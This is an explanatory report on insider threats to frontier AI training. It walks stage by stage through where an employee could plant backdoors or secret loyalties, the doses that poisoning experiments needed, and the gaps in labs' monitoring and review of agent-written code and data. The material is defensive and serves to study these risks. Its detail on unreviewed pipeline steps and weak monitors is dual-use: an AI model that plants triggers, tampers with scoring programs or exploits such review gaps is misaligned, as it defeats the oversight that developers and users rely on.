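# Insider leverage and visibility at each stage of frontier model training

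## How a frontier model is trained and what an implant is

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the network makes predictions on example after example, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly each time to improve the next prediction. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished model follows, so anyone who can change the examples, the scoring or the weights can change the model's behavior without the change appearing in any code.

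An implant is a behavior that someone has deliberately and covertly put into a model. Many implants stay inactive until a particular feature, such as a string, topic, file path or date, appears in the input. That feature is the trigger, and researchers call an implant with a trigger a backdoor. Much of the experimental work assumes that an outsider creates the backdoor by posting poisoned documents on the public web. An insider, meaning a person with legitimate access to a laboratory's data, training code, weights or release process, can act at many more points. At some of those points the data runs to trillions of words, more than any person could read, and at others it is only a hundred thousand prompts.

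### From web pages to a released model

Few developers publish the data behind a model. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, did so for a family of models with 7 and 32 billion weights, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the size of every dataset. The leading commercial models are larger and draw on more private data, so the figures below show proportions and are not estimates for any particular company.

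The work starts with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which together hold 252.6 billion documents. Simple software rules remove spam, adult pages, fragments and text in languages other than English, which leaves 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies, near copies and repeated passages reduces the pool to 9.7 billion. Classifiers then sort the pages into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, and the team sets how often each of the resulting 480 groups appears in training. In one example, the worst 40% of pages are excluded and the best 5% appear seven times. The team also adds academic papers, computer code, mathematics and encyclopedias, which brings the final mix to 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

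Pretraining on this mix uses over 90% of the computing power that goes into the base model. It took about 44 days for the 32-billion-weight model. During this stage, the model learns to continue any kind of text and gains most of its knowledge of the world.

Mid-training comes next, a much shorter phase that uses selected and often synthetic data. The team used 100 billion tokens of mathematics, code, questions with answers, worked reasoning and good web pages. They chose the sources through small trial runs and then five rounds of tests on full-size candidate mixes. The actual training took about a day and a half. The team then trained the model on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on its size, to teach it to handle long documents.

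Post-training turns this base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate about 2.27 million example responses, most of them written by other companies' models. Preference training then uses 200,000 pairs of responses, each with one marked as better. Many laboratories have human raters make these judgments, but Ettinger and colleagues used a large model's response as the better one and a very small model's response as the worse one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the last stage, the model writes its own answers to 104,869 prompts and receives a score for each. A program checks the mathematics, runs the code against tests, or sends the answer to another model for grading. Anyone who edits the scoring program affects every answer it scores, so the number of prompts understates an insider's potential influence at this stage.

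Between stages, someone has to choose which checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, goes forward. For the SFT stage, the team trained candidates at four learning rates, compared them on benchmarks, asked each one a set of informal questions, and averaged two of them to make the final version. The whole sequence took about 56 days, including nine days of post-training. After the release, the team continued its best RL run for another 21 days and published the result as a new version.

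The table shows how quickly the datasets shrink from one stage to the next. The last column gives the share of each dataset that 250 items would make up. In pretraining experiments cited in *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), 250 poisoned documents put a backdoor into models of up to 13 billion weights. The same number might not work at another stage.

| Stage | Data for Olmo 3 | 250 items as a share |
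|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens, 3.87 billion documents | 1 in 15 million |
| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens, 236 million documents | 1 in 940,000 |
| Long-document training (smaller model) | 50 billion tokens, 80 million documents | 1 in 320,000 |
| SFT | 2.27 million examples | 1 in 9,100 |
| Preference training | 200,000 pairs | 1 in 800 |
| RL | 104,869 prompts | 1 in 420 |

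The unit matters when comparing these numbers. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the smaller Olmo 3 model used 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining, 150 billion for mid-training and long documents together, and 45 billion for post-training. In tokens, post-training is still about a third the size of mid-training, because a single example with worked reasoning can run to thousands of tokens. For a second open model, the paper lists 8 trillion, 3.2 trillion and 37.5 billion tokens, so its mid-training was about twenty times the size of Olmo 3's. A dose, the number of poisoned examples or tokens that an implant needs, therefore means little without the size of the dataset around it.

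### What makes an implant work

An implant must work when its trigger is present and leave the model's behavior normal otherwise. Testers measure the first requirement with the attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the implanted behavior. For the second, they measure how often the behavior appears without the trigger. They also compare the model's clean accuracy, its score on ordinary tasks, with that of an otherwise identical model trained without the poison.

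Suppose testers give a coding model 200 prompts that contain the trigger, and it writes the planted flaw into 180 of its answers. The attack success rate is 90%. On 1,000 prompts without the trigger, the flaw appears once and the model solves 810 tasks, compared with 812 for the same model without the implant, so it seems normal. A model that wrote the flaw into every program would have a 100% attack success rate, but its first users would catch it. The testers in this example knew the trigger, which real testers don't. If the trigger appears in one input in a million, a test of 1,000 random prompts has about a 0.1% chance of containing it.

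Real figures can look much like the invented ones. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then gave the models clean post-training as agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was a file path containing a company's name, and the implanted behavior was to run an attacker's command. The largest model ran the command on 92.7% of triggered prompts and in 0.0% of samples on a standard set of ordinary requests. After pretraining, it averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. When the trigger was instead a rare string placed in material that the agent reads, the success rate was only 10.5%.

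Hu and colleagues' 92.7% is the share of prompts for which the command appeared at least once in 32 tries. If every try succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^32, so a *p* of just 8% would give 93%. Attack success rates are therefore comparable only if they count tries in the same way. Real prompts differ from one another, so the 8% is not an estimate of the single-try rate, which Hu and colleagues report separately. For an agent that meets its trigger repeatedly, the 32-try rate is arguably more relevant than the single-try rate.

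Some implants have no fixed trigger. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned three sizes of an open model to encourage harmful acts in favor of one politician, but only with users who already held extreme views that would help that politician. The behavior appeared in about 70% of conversations that met this condition. It was absent from 97.5% to 98.5% of similar conversations that didn't, and from at least 99% of those about a different politician. A fixed trigger trained under matched conditions reached nearly 100% in fewer than 1,000 samples. The model learned the vaguer condition more slowly and followed it less reliably, but kept its normal behavior elsewhere almost as well as with the fixed trigger.

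Lamerton and Roger's models sit between a simple backdoor and a full secret loyalty. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, from the research organization Forethought, defines a model as secretly loyal when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests without disclosing this. It grades such loyalties by how broad the conditions for acting are and how far the model itself chooses what to do. Some published rankings of attack routes cover only the more sophisticated implants. In the earlier essay *Secretly Loyal AIs*, for example, Banerjee explicitly excludes models that merely drop their refusals on reading a password, and doubts that poisoned pretraining data could create more than a basic backdoor. That doubt is a reason to rank pretraining low as a route to secret loyalties, but not as a route to simple triggered behaviors, which are easier to implant and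 are the main concern here.

### Four measures that can disagree

Leverage is how much a given amount of access at one stage can change the released model. Insider advantage is what an employee can do at that stage that an outsider could not. Visibility is the chance that colleagues notice the change or that filters, logs or tests reveal it. Persistence is whether the implant still works after all later training.

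In Hu and colleagues' pretraining experiment, the attacker could only add documents to the corpus and did not know the model's design, the rest of the data or the later training. The implant still survived that training. With the file-path trigger, its success rate was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after RL. Leverage and persistence were both high, but an employee who contributed the same documents would have gained little advantage from being an insider.

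An employee who can add text after the filters have run would be certain that it reaches the final training mix. Banerjee and Aarne describe outside poisoning as "spray and pray", since an outsider cannot tell which documents will get through. In Olmo 3, about 3.15 billion web documents reached the final mix, or one in 80 of those crawled. This is only a rough guide to an outsider's odds, because duplicates account for much of the loss and an original, well-written page would do better. The employee's advantage matters less if outsiders can make up for it by posting more, which may be quite easy on the open web.

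In post-training, the balance shifts toward insiders because most of the data is private. Banerjee and Aarne argue that poisoning it therefore generally takes inside access. The insider advantage is then large, however much leverage this stage turns out to offer. Banerjee and Aarne also acknowledge that some post-training data is public and that outsiders can influence the feedback companies collect from users. Many of Olmo 3's fine-tuning prompts, for example, came from public collections. A laboratory that uses public prompts gives outsiders a way into post-training.

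A team could in principle check 200,000 preference pairs, but not 3.87 billion documents. Banerjee and Aarne nevertheless think post-training data probably gets less vetting, because companies expect attackers on the web and may underestimate the threat from their own staff. This is their judgment, and they give no measurements to support it. They also note that a trigger written out in plain text makes poisoned examples easier to find.

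An implant added late in training is more likely to persist because less training remains that could remove it. If an insider swaps the finished weights for another set, no further training follows, but the new file will not match the recorded checksum.

### Kinds of insider

An insider's options depend on which systems their account can change. A data engineer works on crawlers, filters and the proportions of the data mix, and so can alter an enormous volume of text but has only loose control over how that text affects the model's behavior. The engineer can influence the model without adding a document, because the quality classifier alone determines whether a page is dropped or appears seven times.

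A post-training researcher handles far less data, but that data directly affects how the assistant responds, and the researcher can often edit the scoring programs for RL too. Running odd experiments is also part of the job. The Olmo 3 team, for example, ran each post-training stage several times with different settings. An infrastructure administrator may never look at a training example, but has access to the computing cluster, the storage that holds the finished weights, and sometimes the logs that would reveal a change to those weights.

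Contractors outside the company supply data or rate responses, and they usually see little of how their work is used. Banerjee and Aarne want laboratories to scrutinize purchased data more closely. Individual raters look like a less promising route for an attacker. In *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee considers that route improbable because it would take so much labor, the raters are anonymous, and bribing them would leave a paper trail. That argument is about loyalties, however, and a simple trigger might need far fewer ratings.

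Executives rarely touch training data, but they can often override security controls, give a business reason for unusual access and influence internal reviews. Banerjee and Aarne single them out for these reasons, but also warn that junior researchers and engineers have hands-on access and much less organizational visibility. Authority over release matters separately from technical skill. Banerjee points out in the earlier essay that giving a private copy of a model a hidden behavior may be easy, and that the hard part is getting that copy adopted as the one everybody uses.

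An insider may also be working for somebody else. The threat model in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) covers foreign powers, company employees, misaligned AI systems and combinations of these. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee expects several states to have covert access inside the leading companies by the time AI research is automated. "Insider" therefore covers recruited employees as well as disgruntled ones, and a control that checks only for personal grievances would miss the recruited ones.

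## How many people work on each stage and what review laboratories disclose

The broadest definitions of an insider include every current and former employee of a laboratory. Britain's national authority for personnel security adopted one such definition in 2023, as Martin and Mercer (2025) explain in *I'm Sorry Dave*. The number of people who can change what happens at a particular stage of training is more useful for judging the risk of an implant.

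Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't publish how many people work on each stage of training. The closest public evidence is the list of contributors in a model's technical report, along with a few figures on contractors and on access to weights.

### What contributor lists show

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has one of the more detailed contributor lists from a commercial laboratory, crediting about 280 people by the work they did. Roughly 35 worked on pretraining data, about two dozen monitored the main pretraining run, and about 40 contributed datasets for reinforcement learning and alignment. Many names appear in more than one group, so one person could have worked on several stages. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) names more than 500 people but groups them by how long they worked on the project. Core contributors worked on it for at least two-thirds of its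 duration, and the others for at least a fifth. The list does not show who handled the data.

Newer lists vary widely in length. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek credits about 150 people with research and engineering and about 30 with data annotation. Olmo 3 has fewer than 100 authors, who covered every stage from crawled pages to released models. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) names more than 3,000 people but doesn't divide them by stage. If one in eight worked on pretraining data, as at OpenAI in 2023, that group would have almost 400 people. This is probably too high, because such a long list includes many people who work on products and general infrastructure, but it can serve as a rough upper limit.

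Author lists are a poor guide to who has write access, meaning permission to change a file or a setting. A credited author may have designed a benchmark without ever having permission to edit a dataset, while a storage administrator who has that permission may not be listed. Laboratories also grant permissions to whole teams, and people sometimes keep them after moving to other work. The lists therefore suggest how many people a stage needs, but the number who could alter it may be much higher.

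### Contractors and other suppliers

The largest group, the contractors who give human feedback, is mostly missing from the lists. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an article on the risk report that Anthropic published in August, gives a rare figure for the group's size. About 50,000 people had access to the company's human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026 and generated around 133 million exchanges with its models. The great majority could hold open-ended conversations as well as rate fixed sets of answers. Outside vendors vetted these people, and Anthropic judged many of the vendors' screening processes inadequate for the biological-weapons risk it was examining.

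The average is about 2,700 exchanges per person, more than ten times the 250 documents used in the pretraining experiments. One rater's output could therefore matter even though it is a tiny share of the total. But the platforms were also used for testing and for deliberate attempts to break the models' safeguards, and Anthropic does not say how many exchanges became training data.

Employers also know less about contractors than about staff. Martin and Mercer observe that many technology companies give fine-tuning work to poorly paid gig workers whose values are largely unknown. A laboratory can compensate by having several people rate the same item or by comparing raters, but it can't assume that its employee screening covers contractors.

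Other data comes from people no laboratory could list. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of a project that collects developers' disclosures, records that Anthropic gets data from web crawls, its own products, licensing, human annotators and model generation. Employees of the seller have handled a licensed collection, and product data comes from users. These people can supply material to a stage but usually can't see what the laboratory keeps, so they are somewhere between insiders and outsiders.

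### Which insiders the security rules cover

Access to the weights is better documented than access to data. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes a security program meant to stop most non-state attackers and "unsophisticated insiders". The program does not cover sophisticated insiders, because defending against them would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The company defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them.

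That definition depends on access rather than skill or training, so even a new engineer meets it if they have permission to use the right cluster. It therefore puts many of the people best placed to swap a checkpoint or alter a training run outside the program's scope. Outside readers disagree widely about how many people meet the definition. Some had assumed 50 to 100, while one critic of the wording estimated 2,000 to 3,000. Part of the dispute is whether staff at data center operators count as insiders.

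Some controls still apply to what is out of scope. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests for access to weights and other sensitive resources. Privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, only approved devices can reach systems that contain weights, and software checks centralized logs for unusual patterns. These measures would make it harder to act alone or without leaving a record. But several other measures, such as the limit on how fast data can leave the network, address theft, and someone who plants an implant doesn't need to take anything out. The description also includes no requirement that the second employee review each change made after access is approved.

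OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also concentrated on theft. *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes an internal OpenAI service that grants temporary access to sensitive resources and can require several approvers. OpenAI also required more than one person to approve code before it entered deployment branches. This is one of the more relevant disclosures for training security, but it is two years old and covers infrastructure code, which may not include datasets.

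The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* tie their security recommendations to levels defined by the research organization RAND. A laboratory at RAND's third level should be able to stop insider threats as well as criminal groups. Google DeepMind recommends that level for models that could substantially accelerate AI research, and a lower one for some other dangerous capabilities. RAND designed the levels around the theft of model weights, so reaching the third level would not by itself show that a laboratory would notice an insider's change to a training set.

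### Commitments and evidence

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the company's own plans in one column and its recommendations for all developers in another. Its most demanding standard for insiders is in the second column, which calls for a strong argument that even malicious employees with the greatest possible access would not be much better able to cause a catastrophe, including by modifying models without authorization. Anthropic expects this to require controls on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". The company says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

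The recommendation applies once AI can fully automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. In an amended securities filing dated November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had reached this threshold, based on the progress it expects from future models rather than on what it has observed so far. The strongest insider standard therefore now covers Anthropic's situation, but the company is still not required to follow it.

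Anthropic plans to collect logs of all critical development activity and have AI search them for threats, including "concerning behavior by insiders". Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets January 1, 2027 as the target date for moving toward this "eyes on everything" state. A broader effort to harden internal systems against attacks on weights and training is due by July 1. Anthropic treats the roadmap's contents as public goals and reserves the right to change them. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* finds little in the policy's February version likely to constrain the company, but expects Anthropic to act on the risks as it understands them.

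Anthropic withholds parts of its public roadmap to avoid telling attackers too much about its protections, but full-time employees receive the unredacted version, including any who intend harm. There is a good reason to share it with them, because employees who know what the controls should be can notice when they are missing, and the policy lets staff report violations anonymously. Controls that rely on secrecy will still protect less well against employees than against outsiders.

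Monitoring has improved since the summer, though gaps probably remain. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), monitoring after the fact did not yet cover all employees or all use on sensitive clusters. On August 31, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended this monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier models as agents. An unspecified share of those uses is still not covered. Because the extension concerns what AI agents do, it also doesn't establish how well the company would detect a person editing a dataset.

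Anthropic has reported the result of a dedicated check only for fine-tuning data. Its *Previous goals* (2026) records a plan to review a representative sample of post-training data and rewards for egregious conflicts with the constitution, the company's public description of how its model should behave. Anthropic ran the review, found nothing that its existing reviews were not already catching, and stopped running it routinely. A recent repeat on a sample of training data flagged nothing.

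This is mildly reassuring about gross errors and implies that other reviews exist, but it is much weaker evidence against implants. The check looked for conflicts that the Claude model could detect, and an example containing a rare trigger might look harmless on its own. Anthropic also hasn't said how large the sample was or whether anyone planted test examples to see if the check would find them. Without such a test, finding nothing could mean either that the data was clean or that the check missed the problems in it.

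Anthropic disclosed a more concrete form of review for reinforcement learning. After a series of security incidents involving its models, it paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks and added a classifier to monitor them. Most training resumed, but some high-risk environments stayed paused until people could review them. These measures were meant to keep models from misbehaving during training. A reviewer might also notice a tampered scoring program, but only if the review covers that code as well as the model's opportunities for harm.

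Controls on data can also fail by accident. The Next Web reports that a mechanism for excluding certain material from training broke down repeatedly, and some evaluations leaked into the training data as a result. There was no suggestion of an attack. If unwanted data can reach training by accident, a written rule against it does not show that deliberately inserted data would be stopped.

### What changes when agents write the code

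A conventional code review involves at least two people, one who writes the change and one who reads it, but AI agents now do much of the writing. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged into its codebase as of November 2026, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time in August. At OpenAI's research organization, agents did 5.7 days of work for every day of human labor.

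The employee who requested a change may now be the only person who reads it, and may not read it closely. In February, Anthropic wrote that most users of its coding tool automatically approved code changes and simple commands, though employees still often skimmed or read what the tool produced. Pistillo and colleagues also quote a company's warning that teams may accept changes they don't fully understand. An employee's name on a commit is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that a person knows what the change does.

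Pistillo and colleagues find that companies are close to fully delegating the execution of AI research to agents, including generating and filtering pretraining data and supplying the reward signal in post-training. This reduces the number of people who need to handle each dataset, but not necessarily the number who can alter it, since a single researcher's account may direct many agents with access to several stages. The people who write the agents' instructions and set their permissions gain influence, even if they never open a training file.

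People still set the direction of most work, although their share is falling. Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. An agent "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general request, while people supervise it and approve the results. Anthropic does not report that Claude operates fully autonomously in any category of this work it measured.

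Google DeepMind gave a more direct figure for code in October 2026. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the production code. The other 12% presumably needed neither. Steering a change is different from reviewing it, since an engineer can tell an agent what to build and never read the result, or read every line of a change that the agent planned alone. The two companies' percentages measure different things, so they can't be compared directly.

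People review a very small share of agents' activity for safety. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that the platform therefore produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, which means people read between one in a million and one in two million. They infer that OpenAI's monitors passed on between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions for review. These figures are for agent transcripts, and people probably read a far higher share of merged code.

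The share of flagged transcripts that people read appears to have fallen during the year. In February, Anthropic reported about 10,000 flags and 20 transcripts read each week, or one in 500. The later figures imply one in 2,000. The monitoring system and its coverage changed in between, so the comparison is rough. In both periods, software filtered and summarized the flagged transcripts before people chose which ones to read in full, so the quality of that selection matters more than the ratio.

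The automated monitors perform well in Anthropic's published tests. In an early evaluation, an AI supervisor caught 91% of 187 synthetic examples of subtle attacks and between 98% and 100% of two smaller sets. It also caught all five real sessions that researchers had edited to include sabotage. These results are encouraging for detecting misbehaving agents, but the examples were not designed to represent a human employee altering training data. The researchers who edited the five sessions also did not refine their sabotage to evade the monitor, as a determined insider might.

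Later tests still covered only parts of the process. An April correction to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) clarifies that the company's red-teaming, in which testers imitate attackers, covered one key component of the monitoring system, not all of it. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test, at any company, of the human reviewers who come after the monitors. They propose planting known flaws, such as a backdoored code change, and measuring how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. To test for implants, flaws would have to be planted in datasets and scoring programs as well as in code.

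Agents could nonetheless make review much more thorough than it was. A laboratory with 20 spare engineers can't read every change made by thousands of agents, but other agents can, and they can compare each change with the task's stated purpose. They can also react quickly. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later. Stopping the run took another two and a half hours.

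Whether this leaves a laboratory safer from insiders depends on how independent the reviewing agents are. If they share a model with the agents they check, they may miss the same problems, and an implant in that model could affect both the work and the review. Human approval after an AI recommendation is not fully independent either. In a trial cited by Pistillo and colleagues, each person's AI agent was covertly assigned an option to favor, and people chose that option 86% of the time. A second human signature adds less protection when both signatories rely on the same agent's account of a change.

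### What outside assessors can see

Outside assessors used to work mostly from documents. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, drew on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and a version of Anthropic's February report that included five passages cut from the public one. This access was enough to test Anthropic's reasoning, but it doesn't let a reviewer check whether a dataset matches its description.

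In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. It described the arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. Its other evaluators get less access. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo, which published the handoff report, is therefore also an assessor of OpenAI.

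This access goes beyond testing finished models. Anthropic says it gives embedded evaluators deeper access to models and internal information than external evaluators usually have. The public descriptions don't establish whether evaluators can open complete training datasets, follow a change through the pipeline, or compare a released checkpoint with the run that should have produced it. Employee-like access might include some of this, but many employees can't see every dataset either. At OpenAI, what evaluators can see depends on the scope agreed with each organization.

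METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows both the value and the limits of greater access. METR used internal data to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving, which outsiders could not have done. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Pistillo and colleagues, a planned check of how much computing power went to safety was also dropped partway through. Because the assessment was about the pace of progress, it offers little evidence about the integrity of training data.

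### Estimates by stage

The staff ranges in the table below are estimates for one large laboratory and exclude AI agents. They run from the group sizes for GPT-4 to about one in eight of the names on Gemini 2.5's contributor list. Contributor lists rarely separate mid-training from other work, so the mid-training row is little more than a guess based on how much smaller that stage is. The range for weights reflects disagreement over how many people meet Anthropic's definition of a sophisticated insider. The release row counts people with formal authority. Under Anthropic's policy, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on the company's risk assessment and the resulting deployment plans.

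The review column includes only what companies have disclosed. A laboratory may keep stronger controls private, so the lack of a public record is weak evidence that a control is missing.

| Stage | Estimated people able to change it | Disclosed review | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 35 to 400 staff, plus anyone who can publish on the web | Automated filtering; shared approval of some infrastructure code at OpenAI in 2024 | Low for staff numbers and for current review |
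| Mid-training data | 10 to 100 staff | No review specific to this stage | Very low |
| Supervised fine-tuning data | 40 to 400 staff, plus contractors and data suppliers | Existing reviews at Anthropic, with few details; extra sampling check no longer routine | Low for numbers; moderate for the sampling check |
| Preference data | Tens to hundreds of staff; about 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's feedback platforms over 11 months | Screening by outside vendors; the sampling check covered post-training data and rewards | Moderate for contractors with access; low for how many affected training |
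| Reinforcement learning | 40 to 400 staff | Classifier in higher-risk environments at Anthropic; manual review of some | Low for numbers; moderate for review |
| Stored weights and checkpoints | 50 to 3,000 people | Second employee approves access at Anthropic; central logging | Low for numbers; fairly high that the controls exist |
| Release decision | Two officials at Anthropic, with many others preparing the evidence | Internal feedback on risk reports; board and trust receive the decision | High for formal authority; low for informal influence |

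## Trigger documents in pretraining data

Most pretraining text comes from people with no connection to the laboratory, so an employee and an outsider can both try to get a poisoned document into it. The employee's advantage depends on which pipeline steps they can change and how many documents the implant needs.

### The route from a web page to the model

A page enters the pipeline when a crawler downloads it. An outsider can publish a page but can't control whether it is crawled, because the laboratory, or an archive such as Common Crawl, chooses which sites to visit and when. An employee who runs the crawler can add a site to its list, or add a file that never appeared on the web. Software then extracts the readable text and discards menus and other clutter, and it may discard the outsider's text too. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through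 Computational Propaganda*, replaced real comments on archived web pages with test messages and processed the pages with the tools used for Olmo 3. Extraction kept about 72% of the messages.

Deduplication removes copies and near copies, so an outsider who posts the same text on a thousand sites may end up with a single copy in the corpus. An employee can change how similar two documents must be before the software drops one. But that would affect millions of other documents and would probably show up in the size of the deduplicated corpus.

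Quality and safety filters remove far more. Of the pages whose messages survived extraction, 28.8% passed the general rules, 40.4% of those passed the language checks, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality classifier, which leaves 5.5%. Outsiders normally can't see a commercial laboratory's filters, but they can test text on the filters that open projects publish. An employee can read the company's own rules and may be able to change a threshold or the classifier's training examples of good text.

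An employee who controls the proportions at the mixing step can have the model train on the same document several times, which no outsider can do directly. The main dose experiments used separate documents, so they don't show whether training on one document seven times has as much effect as training on seven different ones.

Tokenizing turns the text into long lists of numbers. A loading program then feeds these to the model in batches, and determines which documents appear together and how late in the run they appear. Outsiders have no access to either step. An employee with access could alter the tokenized files after every text filter has run, and a colleague who opened one would see only numbers. A laboratory can still catch such a change by comparing the files' checksums with earlier ones, or by turning the numbers back into text and filtering it again.

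Banerjee identifies three points at which an employee could add trigger documents. Before filtering, an employee has little advantage over an outsider beyond knowing the filters, and adding the documents can pass for ordinary data collection. After filtering but before training, few people have a legitimate reason to add documents. Banerjee thinks that monitors may flag the change and that the laboratory may have made the filtered corpus read-only.

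The third point is during the run itself, and Banerjee admits not knowing how that attack would work. An employee would need access to the live data of a run that colleagues are watching closely. However, they mainly watch the model's error rate and the state of the hardware, and a few hundred documents among billions would probably not affect either. From the first point to the last, the documents become more certain to be included, but the change becomes harder to explain as routine work.

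### The 250-document experiments

Pretraining would be a poor target if the amount of poisoned data needed grew with the corpus. Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for Olmo 3 would be almost six billion tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, instead fixed the number of poisoned documents. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

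The researchers trained models of four sizes with 100, 250 or 500 trigger documents, which gave 12 combinations. These models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of a given amount of computing power. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of data, which added 12 more combinations. They ran all 24 three times with different random seeds. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

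The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. Researchers call this a denial-of-service attack because it makes the model useless wherever the trigger occurs. It does little harm, but a model can show it before any post-training, so the team could measure it throughout the run. They could not have done this with a backdoor that makes a model drop its refusals, because the model would not yet have learned to refuse.

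The team measured gibberish using perplexity, which reflects how unlikely each token was given the ones before it. For a text of *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, perplexity is exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*). If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. The team had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the average perplexity of the two sets of continuations. If the trigger raised the average by more than 50, the text had clearly broken down.

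With 250 documents, models of every size passed that mark easily. Charts from Anthropic, which took part in the study, show final rises of about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 520 for the other three. With 500 documents, all four ended between about 355 and 460. With 100 documents, no model learned the behavior reliably. The researchers tested no amounts between 100 and 250, so the threshold could lie anywhere in that range.

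The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard 12 billion training tokens and about 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. The implant was no weaker in the largest model, although the poisoned share was almost 22 times smaller.

Changing the amount of clean text at a fixed model size also made little difference. The smallest model began to produce gibberish after a similar number of poisoned documents whether it trained on half the standard amount of clean text, the standard amount or double. This is probably because the trigger almost never occurs in clean text, so adding more does little to undo what the model learned from the poisoned documents. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which could partly offset the smaller share of poisoned documents in their training data.

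### Switching from English to German

Gibberish is a crude test because the model's output only has to become incoherent, so Souly and colleagues also tested a more specific behavior, in which the trigger makes the model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed training from saved checkpoints of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when their share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%. The formula they fitted to these results doesn't include dataset size, though they warn that small changes in the data could produce a different formula.

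The implant was fairly precise. Poisoning did not make the model switch languages without the trigger, except sometimes after a similar phrase. Further clean training corrected most of these mistaken switches but also slowly weakened the implant. Scores on eight standard benchmarks stayed within one percentage point of the clean model's.

These runs also resemble an attack during training, since they add the poison partway through. In one experiment, the researchers started from checkpoints about a quarter, half and 99% of the way through the original run and trained each on batches of only poisoned examples. With the learning rate held constant, the implant worked after four batches in every case, so the timing mattered little.

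However, four batches contain about 4,100 examples, many more than 250. The behaviors differ, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but other runs confirmed that concentrating poisoned examples in fewer batches makes each one less effective. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behavior. Control over the loader may therefore add less to an employee's leverage than it seems to, because an outsider's documents would be scattered at random, which is already an efficient arrangement.

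### From 13 billion weights to the frontier

Olmo 3's pretraining mix is about 23 times the largest dataset in these experiments, so the constant dose would have to hold over another increase about as large as the one from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens. The ratio of data to weights is even further outside the tested range. Souly and colleagues tested up to 40 tokens per weight, while the smaller Olmo 3 model had about 850.

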